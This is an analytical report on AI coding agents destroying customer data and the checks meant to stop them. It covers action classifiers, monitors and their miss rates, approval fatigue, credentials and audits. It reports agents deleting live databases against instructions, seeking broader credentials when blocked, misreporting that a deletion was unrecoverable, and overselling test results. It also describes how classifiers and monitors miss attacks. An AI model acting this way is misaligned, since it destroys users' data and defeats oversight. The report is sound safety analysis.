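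Only the model developer can change a model's behaviour in every tool that uses it. A company that rents a closed model cannot alter its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the company's instructions to the model affect only its own product. When the model developer releases a better-trained version, every tool that switches to it gets the improvement, but tools that stay on an older model do not.

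The model developer finishes training before the customer connects the model to anything. One customer's storage volume might hold scrap data from a test, while another's holds the only copy of a year's bookings. If both volumes have meaningless identifiers, the commands to delete them would look the same. A model that refused all deletions could not help the customer who wanted the scrap data gone. Training cannot teach the model what each volume contains, but it can make the model more likely to look this up or ask.

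### How a harness checks each action

The harness can at least include instructions for when the model should stop and ask. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a "confirmation policy" that lists the actions needing the user's approval. In the simulated offices, OpenAI found that the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An application developer can write a similar policy for its own tool, and it will probably help most with models that have more unintended outcomes without one. Still, an instruction only makes an action less likely, and the safety rules Crane wrote for his project did not stop his agent.

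An action classifier can block a command even when the model has ignored its instructions. Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented example. Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and the customer can usually undo those edits with version control.

The classifier judges everything else in two stages. First, a quick filter decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks the action, the classifier considers it again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. At both stages it compares the action with more than twenty default rules against things such as mass deletion, disabling logs, searching for usable credentials and skipping a required review. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action.

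The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not use them to get an action approved. However, the missing tool results might have shown that a volume was live. By default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

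When the harness blocks an action, the session continues, and the harness gives the agent the reason and prompts it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness hands the decision to the customer, or stops the process if nobody is available.

### What the March figures mean

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (the false-positive rate) and let through 17% of harmful ones (the false-negative rate).

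The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, or about nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier could be better or worse at catching those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code) had not agreed to let it overwrite the pull request's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

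The cost comes from the balance between the two kinds of error. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million actions, 100 would be harmful, and the two designs would compare as follows:

| Design | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | About 7 | About 85,000 |
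| Both stages | About 17 | About 4,000 |

The second stage prevents about 81,000 mistaken blocks but lets about ten more harmful actions through. For most programming this trade-off is sensible, since a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. A company whose agent can access its only copy of customer records might prefer the stricter filter. Anthropic makes this choice for everyone on the default settings, although customers can add rules.

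Mistaken blocks also make the evidence from customers harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so the figure alone does not show that the classifier stopped anything harmful at Gusto. Anthropic's own incidents are more convincing. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing, the agent tried to take a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

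Outside testers have also found misses. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, found that the classifier missed 12% of synthetic malicious actions, which fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test instructions planted by attackers, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the auto mode result.

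OpenAI's Codex has a comparable check called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It made a larger difference in the Trajectory Labs test, where the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version, which might do better.

### Do customers read what they approve?

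A permission prompt gives the decision to the person most likely to know which database matters. In practice, people approve almost every prompt. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Finding out whether they notice dangerous commands requires a test that includes some.

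Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a specially built environment. They knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did nothing except record the answer. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

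The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many similar ones. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

In the study, the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have blocked about sixteen if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. The two checks tended to fail on the same commands, so adding a prompt after the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

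Anthropic tested its own product in conditions it chose. The testers' own code and data were not at risk, and an owner might check a command more carefully if it could destroy the business. The testers also saw only clearly dangerous commands, while many dangerous commands in real use look routine until someone checks what they affect. The gap is still large enough that the classifier probably does better than a tired person clicking through prompts. The result is weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews one planned change to a live database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

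Many customers had already turned off or bypassed the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. For these customers, the realistic alternative to a classifier was no check. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, because they would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

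Users do pay attention to some requests for approval, and they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. This may be because plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the job in terms users understand. When a prompt shows a deletion request with a volume's identifier, the user has to work out the consequences alone. Application developers could improve their prompts by showing fewer of them and stating what each action would destroy.

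### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

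These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that customers ran a million sessions in each mode, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The flagged manual sessions would include 63 serious cases and the flagged automatic ones 72, so auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions but cause more harm overall. If the systems had flagged equal numbers, auto mode would be safer on both measures. Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's published percentages which case is closer to the truth.

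Auto mode was also still optional, so the customers who chose it may have had different habits or less dangerous tasks. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions. Anthropic could run such a test more easily than most because it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August.

### Limiting what a command can destroy

The infrastructure provider can reduce the damage without judging anyone's intentions. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends giving an agent temporary credentials that cover only the current task and keeping production credentials out of development environments. It also advises customers to run agents in sandboxes that cannot access stored passwords and keys.

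A narrow credential might apply to only one project, permit reading but not deletion, or expire after an hour. A token that only permitted changes to web domains could not have deleted the PocketOS volume, no matter which agent or person held it. The provider has to offer such a token, and the customer has to choose it. Railway's ordinary tokens are not that narrow, so its customers could not easily restrict access this far.

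Narrow credentials can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to contain, because an agent with too little access meets more errors, and some models respond to an error by looking for another way in. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of OpenAI's barrier tests. A narrow token therefore gives little protection if the agent can find a broader one in a nearby file. OWASP advises against keeping secrets anywhere in the project folder, and notes that an agent can still read files that git ignores.

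Delaying a deletion helps when a harmful command has already gone through. Railway's 48-hour delay has covered its API as well as its dashboard since the PocketOS incident. The delay protects against human error as much as against agents.

Holding a deleted volume helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that lost a seldom-used archive on a Friday evening and didn't look for it until Monday morning would be too late. Holding the volume also doesn't restore rows that an agent removed from a database still in use, or recall a file that it sent to a stranger. For this or a similar reason, Anthropic treats sending out confidential data more strictly than other dangers. Its auto mode is designed never to approve it, so a customer who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

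Backups protect against more kinds of damage, as long as the agent cannot reach them with the same credential. After a deletion, a company loses whatever changed since its last backup. If it backs up its database once a day, it loses twelve hours of changes on average when the deletion happens at a random time. Keeping a recent copy with another provider takes some storage and effort, but the company can restore from it even if the model, the harness and the first provider have all failed.

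These measures are the hardest to compare with a classifier because nobody reports a miss rate for them. Their advantage is that they fail for different reasons. A tired customer and a classifier may both overlook a dangerous command that doesn't look dangerous, but a 48-hour delay still applies to it.

### Which checks reach a third-party tool?

A third-party tool gets the model's training and whatever checks the model developer runs on its own servers. It has to build the rest.

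| Check | Available to a third-party tool? |
|---|---|
| Training against destructive actions | Yes, when the tool offers that model |
| Instructions on when to ask | The application developer writes its own |
| Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review | No, these belong to the first-party tools |
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | Yes, through one of its interfaces, with limits |
| Permission prompts | The application developer builds its own |
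| Narrow tokens, delayed deletion and backups | Yes, if the infrastructure provider offers them and the customer uses them |

Auto mode is available wherever Claude Code runs, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, but not when Claude runs in another company's harness. One part of auto mode, a scan of incoming text for planted instructions, runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could in principle offer this scan to other tools, but it describes the scan as a feature of auto mode.

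OpenAI has gone further with Astra by monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. The monitoring runs in OpenAI's own products and in the Responses API, so it also covers tools that other companies build on that API. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Enterprise customers can also have alerts sent to their own security staff.

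The monitor may act too late to stop a sudden failure. It runs alongside the agent without holding actions for approval, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. Some tools send each request without the identifiers that would link it to the rest of the conversation, and for these the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the work automatically. The older Chat Completions interface has no such monitoring because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

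Cursor therefore needs its own checks when it runs Claude. Besides the guardrails that Crane cited, Cursor lets customers list files that it should not send to a model. The list helps only if customers know which files contain secrets. Customers also can't estimate how often a guardrail fails from a description of it.

An application developer could copy much of auto mode. Anthropic has published the general design, and in March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that other companies can pay to use. The developer would also need to know the customer's environment, where it has no great advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the environment. In both companies' tools, the customer has to say which systems are live.

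Testing the copied classifier would be harder than building it. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions in March, even with its own staff using the tool and reporting problems. A smaller company would collect examples more slowly. Until it had some, it could not tell whether its classifier missed one harmful action in ten or one in two.

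## Can application developers afford to audit the models they build on?

A small company would have trouble testing its own classifier. The broader claim is that application developers lack the resources to audit the models they build on. "Audit" can mean testing a model before adopting it, watching sessions while customers use the tool, or investigating an incident afterwards, and the costs of these tasks differ widely.

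Small firms have little time for testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator. In 19, developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three relied on feedback from users after release. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Sixteen named unstable output as a main challenge, but only four named safety or compliance. The sample is small and covers AI products in general, so it is only a rough guide to coding tools.

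Larger firms often skip formal tests too, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams, from start-ups to global enterprises. Fifteen did not use a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). Some said that their field had no suitable tasks, or that their clients' set-ups differed too much for a standard test.

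### What it costs to test a model first

Running a coding agent through an ordinary benchmark is fairly cheap. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three leading models, or about $1.40 to $1.90 per problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Most start-ups could pay for one pass, but *EarlyEval* points out that a team may need dozens while it adjusts its agent, so many practitioners cannot afford to test frequently.

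Such benchmarks measure only how often an agent succeeds, and they measure it roughly. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that benchmark results may not be enough to tell a real difference between two agents from chance. On 50 problems, for example, a lead of 70% to 60% could easily be luck.

Testing for rare failures takes far more runs. Suppose a start-up wants to be 95% confident that its agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. By the rule given earlier, it needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. That costs $300,000 at $1 a run, or $430,000 to $560,000 at the SWE-bench prices. If the start-up's customers run 20,000 sessions a month, also at $1 each, $300,000 is its entire model bill for fifteen months.

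Even a model that fails less often than the permitted rate would often fail this test. If its true failure rate were one in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. After one failure, the start-up would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

These sums don't include the work of building a test environment with things the agent could damage. A test for destructive actions needs a believable database, some stray credentials and a reliable way to tell harm from ordinary work, whereas a programming benchmark usually runs in a disposable environment that holds nothing valuable.

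Methods that make benchmarks cheaper are of little use for finding rare harm. Shi and colleagues stop a run once its outcome looks predictable, which cut the text the models had to read by up to 44%. In one example, the agent fixed a bug at step 23 of 45 and then kept testing. Stopping there would have scored the fix correctly but missed any harmful action later in the run, such as a deletion at step 30.

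A start-up gets better value from testing a dangerous situation directly. It could recreate the start of the PocketOS incident by putting a failing login and an unrelated token in a test project, then counting how often the agent uses the token. One hundred runs might cost $100 to $200, plus a few days of an engineer's time, and would easily reveal a difference as large as the one OpenAI found between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in its barrier test. The start-up would learn how the agent behaves in that situation, but not how often customers get into it. It could also miss dangerous situations its engineers hadn't imagined.

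The start-up has to run these tests in its own harness. In *AlphaEval*, the same model's score varied by 11 to 15 points out of 100 depending on the agent product around it. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured system is properly controlled. The submission came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC sells assessments of whole systems, so it has an interest in this argument, but the scores in *AlphaEval* support it.

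### How updates undo earlier tests

A test result applies to one version of the model in one version of the harness. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, a rewritten system prompt, new tools and new credentials. It prefers to retest only what the change could have affected. This works well when a developer adds one tool, because engineers can trace what the tool can reach, but less well for a new model, which might behave differently on any task.

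The cost of the large test therefore recurs. If a tool offers four models and each changes three times a year, the start-up would need twelve tests a year, which would cost $3.6 million at $1 a run. A smaller test of ten dangerous situations, with 100 runs each, would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 per update, or $12,000 to $24,000 a year, which many funded start-ups could afford. It would detect a large increase in misbehaviour in a known situation, but not a small change in the rate of a very rare failure.

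Application developers also have limited control over when the models they build on change. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break their agents' workflows. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version available. Businesses that use the developers' tools have the same problem. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported in August that a new Microsoft coding model had been added to GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, and that the previous version would be retired on 10 September. The firm advised businesses to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse.

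Few small firms trust their own checks after an update. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 17 of 27 companies reported low confidence that an updated version was better, and two reported none. The seven that reported high confidence had established evaluation systems.

### What it costs to watch sessions

Monitoring live sessions takes little computing but can take a lot of labour. Suppose the start-up's 20,000 monthly sessions contain 50 actions each, and ten of those million actions are harmful. A check that misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic measured in March, would catch about eight of the ten but also flag about 4,000 harmless actions. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take 200 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. At $50 an hour, the review would cost $10,000 a month, half as much as running the agents.

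The reviewer would also see about 480 false alarms for every real one, so approval fatigue would probably set in.

Most of this labour disappears if the check blocks the action and lets the agent try another way, as auto mode does. A mistaken block then usually takes a few seconds and a little extra model use, and nobody has to review it. If the agent finds a safer approach after 95% of blocks, about 200 are left for customers, who would spend about ten hours on them in total.

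When a blocked agent retries automatically, it may find another route to the same harmful result, and the check may miss it the second time. The start-up also learns little about how well its check works, because nobody examines the blocks. Reading 100 randomly chosen blocks each month would take five hours, but the sample would have less than a one-in-five chance of containing a harmful action. The two harmful actions that the check missed would be even harder to find among the roughly 996,000 actions it allowed.

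The start-up could estimate the check's miss rate by inserting known harmful actions into copies of old sessions and counting how many the check catches. The estimate would depend on how closely the inserted actions resembled real ones. The start-up would also need its customers' permission to use their sessions this way.

### Buying a monitor

Apollo Research, which tested auto mode with Anthropic, sells a monitor called Watcher. According to Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the monitor works in three stages. Fixed rules decide about 55% of actions immediately. A cheap model screens the rest and passes on about 6% of all actions. A stronger model then rates each of these from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). If the rating reaches a threshold (6 by default), Watcher blocks the action or asks the user.

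Apollo reports that the default version catches 92.9% of high-severity failures, adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and makes them 6–8% slower. For a start-up that spends $20,000 a month on its agents, the extra cost would be $600 to $1,000 a month, before any licence fee. A cheaper "Lite" version catches 88.4% and adds 1–3% to the cost, and there is also a free version. If these figures hold in practice, a developer that can afford to run a coding agent can probably afford some check on it.

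But these are the vendor's own figures, and the catch rate may be lower in real use. Apollo made its test set by inserting failures into real sessions, so the set contains only the kinds of failure Apollo chose to insert. It also optimized Watcher for its own evaluations, which can overstate how well a product will work on new cases.

The 92.9% covers only actions rated 8 to 10. On Apollo's scale, overwriting a team's main branch is a 7, and reading a credential file without a reason is a 5. At the default threshold, Watcher would probably have let the PocketOS agent open the file that contained the token. Destroying production data beyond recovery is a 9, so Watcher should have blocked the deletion, but only if it could identify the volume as live. Customers can list their production systems in Watcher's settings to help with this.

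Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in day-to-day use. In the illustration, that would mean fewer than 1,000 blocks a month, and reviewing all of them would take at most 50 hours. That is well below the 200 hours above, but Apollo and Anthropic tested their checks on different actions and defined harm differently, so we can't conclude from these figures that Watcher is the better product.

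Buying a monitor also doesn't make a company independent of model developers. Watcher uses OpenAI and Anthropic models by default, although buyers can substitute their own. It works immediately with Claude Code and Codex, but connecting it to another tool's harness requires a software kit. Apollo's ties to Anthropic matter to a buyer who wants an independent judge. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists the auto mode tests as Apollo's first outside monitoring campaign. That work probably improved Apollo's understanding of such checks, but it gives Apollo a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose models it monitors.

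### What it costs to investigate an incident

An investigation is often the cheapest of the three tasks, because the harness has already handled most of the evidence. According to AIUC, an investigator needs the agent's inputs and outputs, the files it retrieved, each tool call and its result, the credentials it used, any approvals or blocks, and the consequences. An application developer can record nearly all of this, though it may have to ask the customer or the infrastructure provider about the consequences. AIUC argues that these records are better evidence than a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. If so, hidden reasoning is a smaller obstacle to an investigation than it appears.

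With a complete log, one engineer might reconstruct a simple incident in a day or two. Software can help when there are many sessions to search. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes a mode of the Watcher monitor that searches past sessions for recurring failures and for the reasons a particular agent went wrong. Both approaches work only if the harness kept the logs.

The engineer can also test a possible cause by replaying the session. Suppose she runs it 50 times from just before a deletion, in a copy of the environment, and the agent deletes the volume in 20 of the runs. She then rewrites one instruction in the harness and repeats the test, and the agent deletes the volume in only two. The start-up has found a contributing cause that it can fix itself, and has probably spent less than $200 on model use.

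If no change to the harness makes a difference, the cause is more likely to be the model, which only its developer can retrain. Once the model developer retires that version, the start-up can no longer repeat the experiment.

### Certificates and shared tests

Larger companies can pay outsiders to examine their agents. Cursor, for example, obtained a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC publishes (Moras, *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*). Evaluators ran Cursor's agents through several thousand scenarios in two rounds, some involving unsafe commands or deleting data. They tested the models' safeguards together with Cursor's own, such as a check on risky commands that Cursor, like OpenAI, calls Auto-review. The audit firm Schellman collects evidence about a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman,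 2026). Cursor has to repeat the tests at least every quarter and the full audit every year.

This kind of testing covers the combination of model and harness that customers use, but it can't rule out very rare failures. Even 3,000 scenarios without a failure would only suggest that the rate in such scenarios is below one in 1,000. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, because the scenarios are deliberately difficult. Cursor could also add a new model the day after a quarterly test, and customers would then be using a combination that nobody had tested for the certificate.

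The certificate's independence is also questionable. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the company seeking certification chooses both its auditor and the agent it submits. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their company would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict about losses it insures, but less reason to worry about harm its policies don't cover.

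AIUC has another possible conflict of interest. It helps clients fix weaknesses before it tests them, so it partly judges its own advice (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*, written for Schellman). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the main American accounting body had joined AIUC in offering a certification. But AIUC was still approving its own auditors in November, when the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become one of the few firms accredited to do this work.

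Sigman says an audit usually takes four to eight weeks but gives no price. For a company with five engineers, even the staff time would be a serious expense. The start-up might commission an audit to win a large customer that demands a certificate, but it would learn more about its own agent from the targeted tests described above.

Sharing costs may suit small firms better. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agent runs, so a start-up can search them for reckless behaviour without paying for the runs again. However, the logs cover few harnesses. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that each of the seven benchmarks it took from this collection includes only two harnesses.

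Small toolmakers could also pool their evidence. Fifteen firms with 20,000 sessions a month each would together have the 300,000 sessions needed for the large test. They could instead split the $300,000 cost of test runs and pay $20,000 each. The result would be an average across their tools, so one badly written harness could still be much worse. The firms would also have to agree on a definition of failure and share records that their customers may regard as confidential.

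### What a small firm can do, buy or only request

| Task | Who can do it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test known dangerous situations | The small firm | It finds only the situations its engineers think of |
| Keep a failure rate below one in 100,000 | The model developer, or many small firms together | The result lapses when the model or harness changes |
| Block harmful actions during use | The small firm, or a monitor it buys | The true miss rate remains uncertain |
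| Reconstruct an incident | The small firm, if it keeps logs | It cannot see the same model in other tools |
| Correct a harmful tendency in a closed model | The model developer | The small firm can only report it or change models |

Small firms therefore lack the resources for the second task, but this argument is much weaker for targeted tests, monitoring and investigation. The price of a 300,000-run test is not a fair excuse for a start-up that has done none of these.

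A large toolmaker has less excuse for not auditing the models it builds on. Moras writes that 70% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, use Cursor. With customers like these, Cursor can probably pay for dedicated testers, and it may collect 300,000 sessions quickly enough to learn something before the next update. It can also try to correct a harmful tendency in its own model, Composer, by retraining it. If the same tendency appears in Claude, Cursor can strengthen its own harness or stop offering the model, but only Anthropic can change the model itself.

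## Does a model developer's reputation give it enough reason to prevent failures?

One argument is that a model developer will correct harmful tendencies in its model even if no law or contract forces it to. It sells the same model through its own coding tool, a chatbot and an interface that other companies build on. If the model destroys a customer's data and the story spreads, buyers of all these products may lose confidence in it. The model developer therefore has more to lose than a company that sells one tool, and more reason to spend money on prevention.

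### The economics behind the argument

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how reputation can stop a seller from cutting quality when customers cannot judge it until after they buy. The seller could save money by cutting quality, but it would then lose its future sales. It will maintain quality if those sales earn it a large enough premium, meaning a price above its costs. At an interest rate of 10%, a premium of $1 million a year is worth $10 million today, so a one-off saving of $3 million would not justify losing it.

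In their model, customers discover poor quality soon after buying, and the news reaches everyone else. Rare misbehaviour is much harder to discover. If an agent causes serious harm in one of every 100,000 sessions, a customer who runs 1,000 sessions a year has about a 1% chance of experiencing it that year. The other 99% of customers have to rely on hearing about it from others.

For reputation to work here, someone must notice the failure, people must trace it to the right company, and customers must be able and willing to leave. Suppose that a precaution would prevent k failures a year. Let n be the chance that a failure becomes public, t the chance that the public then blames the model developer, and L the profit the developer loses when that happens. The precaution pays for itself if it costs less per year than:

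k × n × t × L

Suppose a precaution would prevent 50 failures a year, and one failure in 50 becomes public. The public blames the model developer for half of those, and each case in which it does costs the developer $10 million. The precaution is then worth $5 million a year to the developer. If each failure costs customers $200,000, the precaution is worth $10 million a year to them. If it cost $7 million a year, it would save customers more than it cost, but the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it. If the public always blamed the developer, the precaution would be worth $10 million a year to the developer, which would then pay for it.

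These numbers are illustrative, and a larger L could reverse the result. A developer that is very afraid of bad publicity might train its model to refuse useful deletions, and those refusals would harm customers more than the accidents they prevented.

### Which failures become public?

The failures that reach the press are usually sudden and easy to describe, such as a database lost in nine seconds. A false claim that all the tests passed rarely makes the news, although Transluce found severe overselling in nearly 2% of the public sessions it studied. The customer may discover the fault weeks later, or blame a colleague. Businesses may also keep quiet about lost data, because admitting it could drive away their own customers. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to prevent spectacular failures than quiet ones, even if the latter do more damage in total.

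The number of news stories about a model's failures also depends on how widely people use it. Suppose one developer's model runs in 20 million sessions a month and fails in one of every 100,000, while a smaller rival's runs in 2 million and fails at three times the rate. The first model fails 200 times a month and the second 60 times. If one failure in 100 reaches the press, readers see two stories a month about the safer model and one about every seven weeks about the more dangerous one. A customer who judged by the news would choose the more dangerous model.

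Published failure rates would give customers better information, but they would also give critics a number to quote. Anthropic still published its classifier's 17% miss rate in March. In August it compared its results on tests with planted instructions to those of OpenAI's Codex, which suggests that it expects safety to win customers. Such comparisons encourage developers to improve on the tests they choose to publish, but neither company has published how often its models take destructive actions in third-party tools.

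### Who gets the blame?

The best-known case in which a toolmaker took most of the blame happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. Replit's platform also managed his project's database, so the company controlled both the harness and the data.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on code changes, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, and he recovered the data himself. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* nevertheless lists the data loss as permanent.

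According to The Stack, Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither Fortune nor the OECD entry mentioned this. Fortune's article did cite Claude Opus 4 elsewhere as an example of progress, because it had coded by itself for nearly seven hours. A reader of that article would have associated Claude with this achievement and the deletion with Replit.

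Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Within days, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on one could not damage the other. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Publicity had prompted a quick response from Replit, which could prevent this kind of accident without changing the model.

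The publicity put much less pressure on Anthropic, although Claude's tendency to override an instruction may have been part of the problem. Nine months later, an agent running a newer Claude model deleted the PocketOS database despite the safety rules Crane had written. No one can know whether more criticism of Anthropic in 2025 would have prevented the deletion.

Claude was much more prominent in the coverage of PocketOS. Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware both began their headlines with "Claude-powered", though Crane had complained mainly about Cursor and Railway. The OECD's entry on the incident had "AI coding agent" in its title and named neither Claude nor Cursor. Famous names attract readers, so the name in a headline is poor evidence of who was at fault.

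In September 2026, a developer reported a large deletion by Claude Code, a first-party tool. He had asked it to carry out eleven repairs on software for analysing stock-options data, working only on copies. Ten went well, but the last involved clearing out an old test environment that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to.

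The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that it took 103 seconds and also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore the files. The account comes from one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently.

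A single company was behind the tool, so it was clear which developer to blame, and both TechRadar headlines named Claude Code. But Reddit users, in more than 1,400 responses, mostly blamed the customer for not keeping a copy of his project on a remote server. As the story spread, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarised TechRadar's report without mentioning Claude or Anthropic.

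| Incident | Tool and model | Named in headlines or titles | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database, July 2025 | Replit, reportedly on Claude | Replit (OECD); no company (Fortune) | Mostly Replit; some commentators blamed Lemkin |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor on Claude | Claude (Gizmodo, Tom's Hardware); neither (OECD) | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; many critics blamed Crane |
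| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Claude Code on Claude | Claude Code (TechRadar); neither (SC Media UK) | Mostly the customer |

These incidents are known because the press covered them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the public blames each party. But they do show that the public can blame the toolmaker, the customer or AI agents in general instead of the model developer.

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole studied groups whose members are judged partly by the group's record because outsiders cannot see each member's own record clearly. Careful members lose business because of careless ones, and have less to gain from being careful. Tirole showed that a group can keep a bad reputation long after the members who caused it have left. If people conclude that AI coding agents delete files, a developer that halves its own failure rate will get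 only part of the credit.

The same theory applies to the companies that build on one model. A careless toolmaker can damage Claude's reputation, but Anthropic and the other companies whose tools offer Claude suffer most of the lost sales. Anthropic therefore has a reason to set standards for the companies it supplies, and each toolmaker has a reason to let others do the work of preventing failures.

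### Do customers leave?

Even people who suffer a failure may keep using the product. Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use Replit in production if it ignored orders and deleted a database. He later praised how quickly such tools were improving and wrote that the results would be "awesome". He told Fortune that Replit's changes were good steps but the tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

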